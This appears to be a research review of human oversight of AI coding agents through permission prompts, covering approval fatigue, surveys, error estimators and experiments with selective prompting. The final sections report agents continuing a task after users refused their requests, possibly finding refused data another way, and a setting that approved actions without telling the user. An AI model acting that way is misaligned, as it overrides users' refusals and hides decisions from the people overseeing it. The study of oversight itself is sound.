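People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without thinking, but the rate alone is weak evidence, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in a hundred were wrong. The test with the swapped command is much better evidence of inattention, because users should have refused that command.

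Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. This could be because they read plans more carefully than commands, since plans are less frequent and easy to change before the work starts. But users can also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach or want to add a detail. They rarely have such preferences about routine commands, such as listing a folder. The gap between 39% and 3% therefore doesn't measure how much better people are at finding mistakes in plans.

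Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

### Getting used to saying yes

Repetition seems to make people less careful. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar.

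Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found a similar trend in the records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents in public software projects during 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to reduce their comments most.

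Approval of code written by people did not rise in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved during those months, which would justify both more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out. Reviewing a code change also takes much longer than answering an approval prompt, so the effect on prompts could be larger or smaller.

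Habituation can be a problem for systems that learn from their users' approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that a string of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a system shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. An estimator trained on approvals would record a success each time a tired user approved a mistake.

### Careful reviewers of code

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited 124 through social media and referrals and 79 through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Respondents reported how carefully they review generated code and how often they approve seven types of action without close review. These included running destructive commands, reading secrets and changing the configuration of live systems.

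Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other 97. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the survey doesn't establish that the two habits are unrelated. Careful reviewers' odds of often approving at least one type of action without close review could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4 times those of the others.

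"At least one of seven types" is also an easy threshold to meet, since a careful developer might reasonably approve internet searches without close review and still read every deletion command. For individual types, the share who often approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

Specific habits were more informative than overall care. Developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in the code, less often approved four of the riskier types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. They propose that prompts should likewise preview what an action will change, but leave it to future studies to test whether this improves decisions.

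Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, but it may still arise because heavy users both hear about more incidents and face more prompts.

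All of these answers are self-reported, and people may not notice how little attention they pay. Nearly half of the respondents in Salerno's survey said they read requests carefully, while fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous one. The two groups differ, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about the self-reports.

### Prompting only when there is doubt

A system could save the user's attention by asking only about actions that an estimator marks as doubtful. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a session and 10 of them are wrong. A signal flags 80% of the wrong actions and 5% of the right ones. It produces

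$$10 \times 0.80 + 990 \times 0.05 = 57.5$$

prompts, or about 58. Eight of them concern wrong actions, and the other two wrong actions run without a prompt. About one prompt in seven now matters, compared with one in a hundred if the system asks about everything.

This signal is much better than most of the estimators that researchers have tested on agents. If the scores of right and wrong actions follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is

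$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.84 + 1.64}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.96$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and 0.84 and 1.64 are the points that 80% and 95% of a standard bell curve fall below. The best average for single tool calls in the tests by Ye and colleagues was about 0.78 to 0.80. With an AUROC of 0.78, a signal that flags 5% of right actions catches only 29% of wrong ones. To catch 80%, it would have to flag about 40% of right actions.

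Whether fewer prompts make the user safer also depends on how often the user refuses wrong actions. The table compares two hypothetical users. The tiring user refuses 17% of wrong actions in the first 50 prompts and 5% after that, which roughly follows Anthropic's figures. The alert user refuses 60% of wrong actions throughout.

| Wrong and right actions flagged | Prompts | Wrong actions shown | Refused by tiring user | Refused by alert user |
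|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no signal) | 1,000 | 10 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| 95% and 1% | 19 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| 80% and 5% | 58 | 8 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 80% and 40% | 404 | 8 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| 29% and 5% | 52 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |

For the tiring user, a good signal doubles or nearly triples the number of mistakes refused, but most mistakes still get through. A weak signal brings no improvement in safety, although it saves hundreds of prompts. The alert user is always safer with a prompt for every action. In general, if a signal flags a share $s$ of wrong actions, selective prompts stop more mistakes only when

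$$s \cdot c_{\text{selected}} > c_{\text{all}}$$

where each $c$ is the share of wrong actions that the user refuses when a prompt shows them. With $s = 0.8$, the user has to be at least 25% better at spotting mistakes in the selected prompts.

The time saved could help with that. Hossain's participants spent 16 seconds on a short description, and at that rate 1,000 prompts take about four and a half hours. 58 prompts that explain the consequence take about half an hour at 33 seconds each. If the system still asks about every irreversible action, the user will be able to repair most of the unflagged mistakes.

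Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reached a similar result by simulation, using 125 deliberately difficult agent actions. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for a fixed number of prompts, called its capacity, and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 50 prompts, the safest setting was to ask the reviewer to approve 72% of the actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through. Asking for approval of every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through. The result follows from the assumed fatigue, and a reviewer who starts out perfect is very unlike Anthropic's testers.

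### Experiments with fewer prompts

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test with real people. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task, such as reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or refused all 18. For another, a language model let eight actions run and sent the other ten to the user for approval, including all seven that went beyond the task.

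People refused 60% of the excessive actions when asked to approve every action and 54% when asked to approve only selected ones. This difference may be due to chance, since the study's other comparisons have margins of error of 11 to 12 points. The results don't show that fewer prompts made people more selective, even though seven in ten of the selected prompts concerned an excessive action.

The experiment only partly tested the idea. The model judged whether each action fitted the task but didn't estimate the chance of error. The prompts worded each action the same way for both groups, so they didn't explain why the model had flagged it. Eighteen prompts are also too few for much fatigue to build up. Some approvals may have been sensible. For example, 30 of the 34 people who saw every action let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which the task hadn't requested but many users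 might welcome.

A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about under these rules. In 56 cases, people were asked to approve an action they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of these. People in all three groups reported feeling in control, so that feeling is a poor guide to how many unwanted actions a design stops.

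Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared a few well-placed checks with a single check at the end. Their method weighs the time a check takes against the time needed to find and redo faulty steps. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks, and tasks took 14% less time with them. No group confirmed every step, so the study supports occasional checks over a single final check but doesn't show whether they are better than asking every time.

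Some products already ask users to approve only certain actions. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes a model in the coding tool Cursor that blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. After a block, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue, and it interrupts the user in only about 7% of chats. These figures come from the company and don't show whether users make better decisions when a prompt does appear.

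Prompting selectively can also hide decisions from the user. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents and found that the main alternative to frequent prompts was an automated reviewer that users could barely see or control. With one Claude setting labelled "Needs approval", the system sometimes approved an action itself without telling the user. A user who expects a prompt for every risky action may then assume, when none appears, that no such action was taken.

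### What happens after a refusal

Refusing a command doesn't always stop what the user objected to. One of Salerno's interviewees turned down several requests from OpenAI's agent Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on with the task. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex's new approach was consistent with the earlier refusals. An agent denied permission to read a password file could, for example, look for the same password elsewhere. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach.
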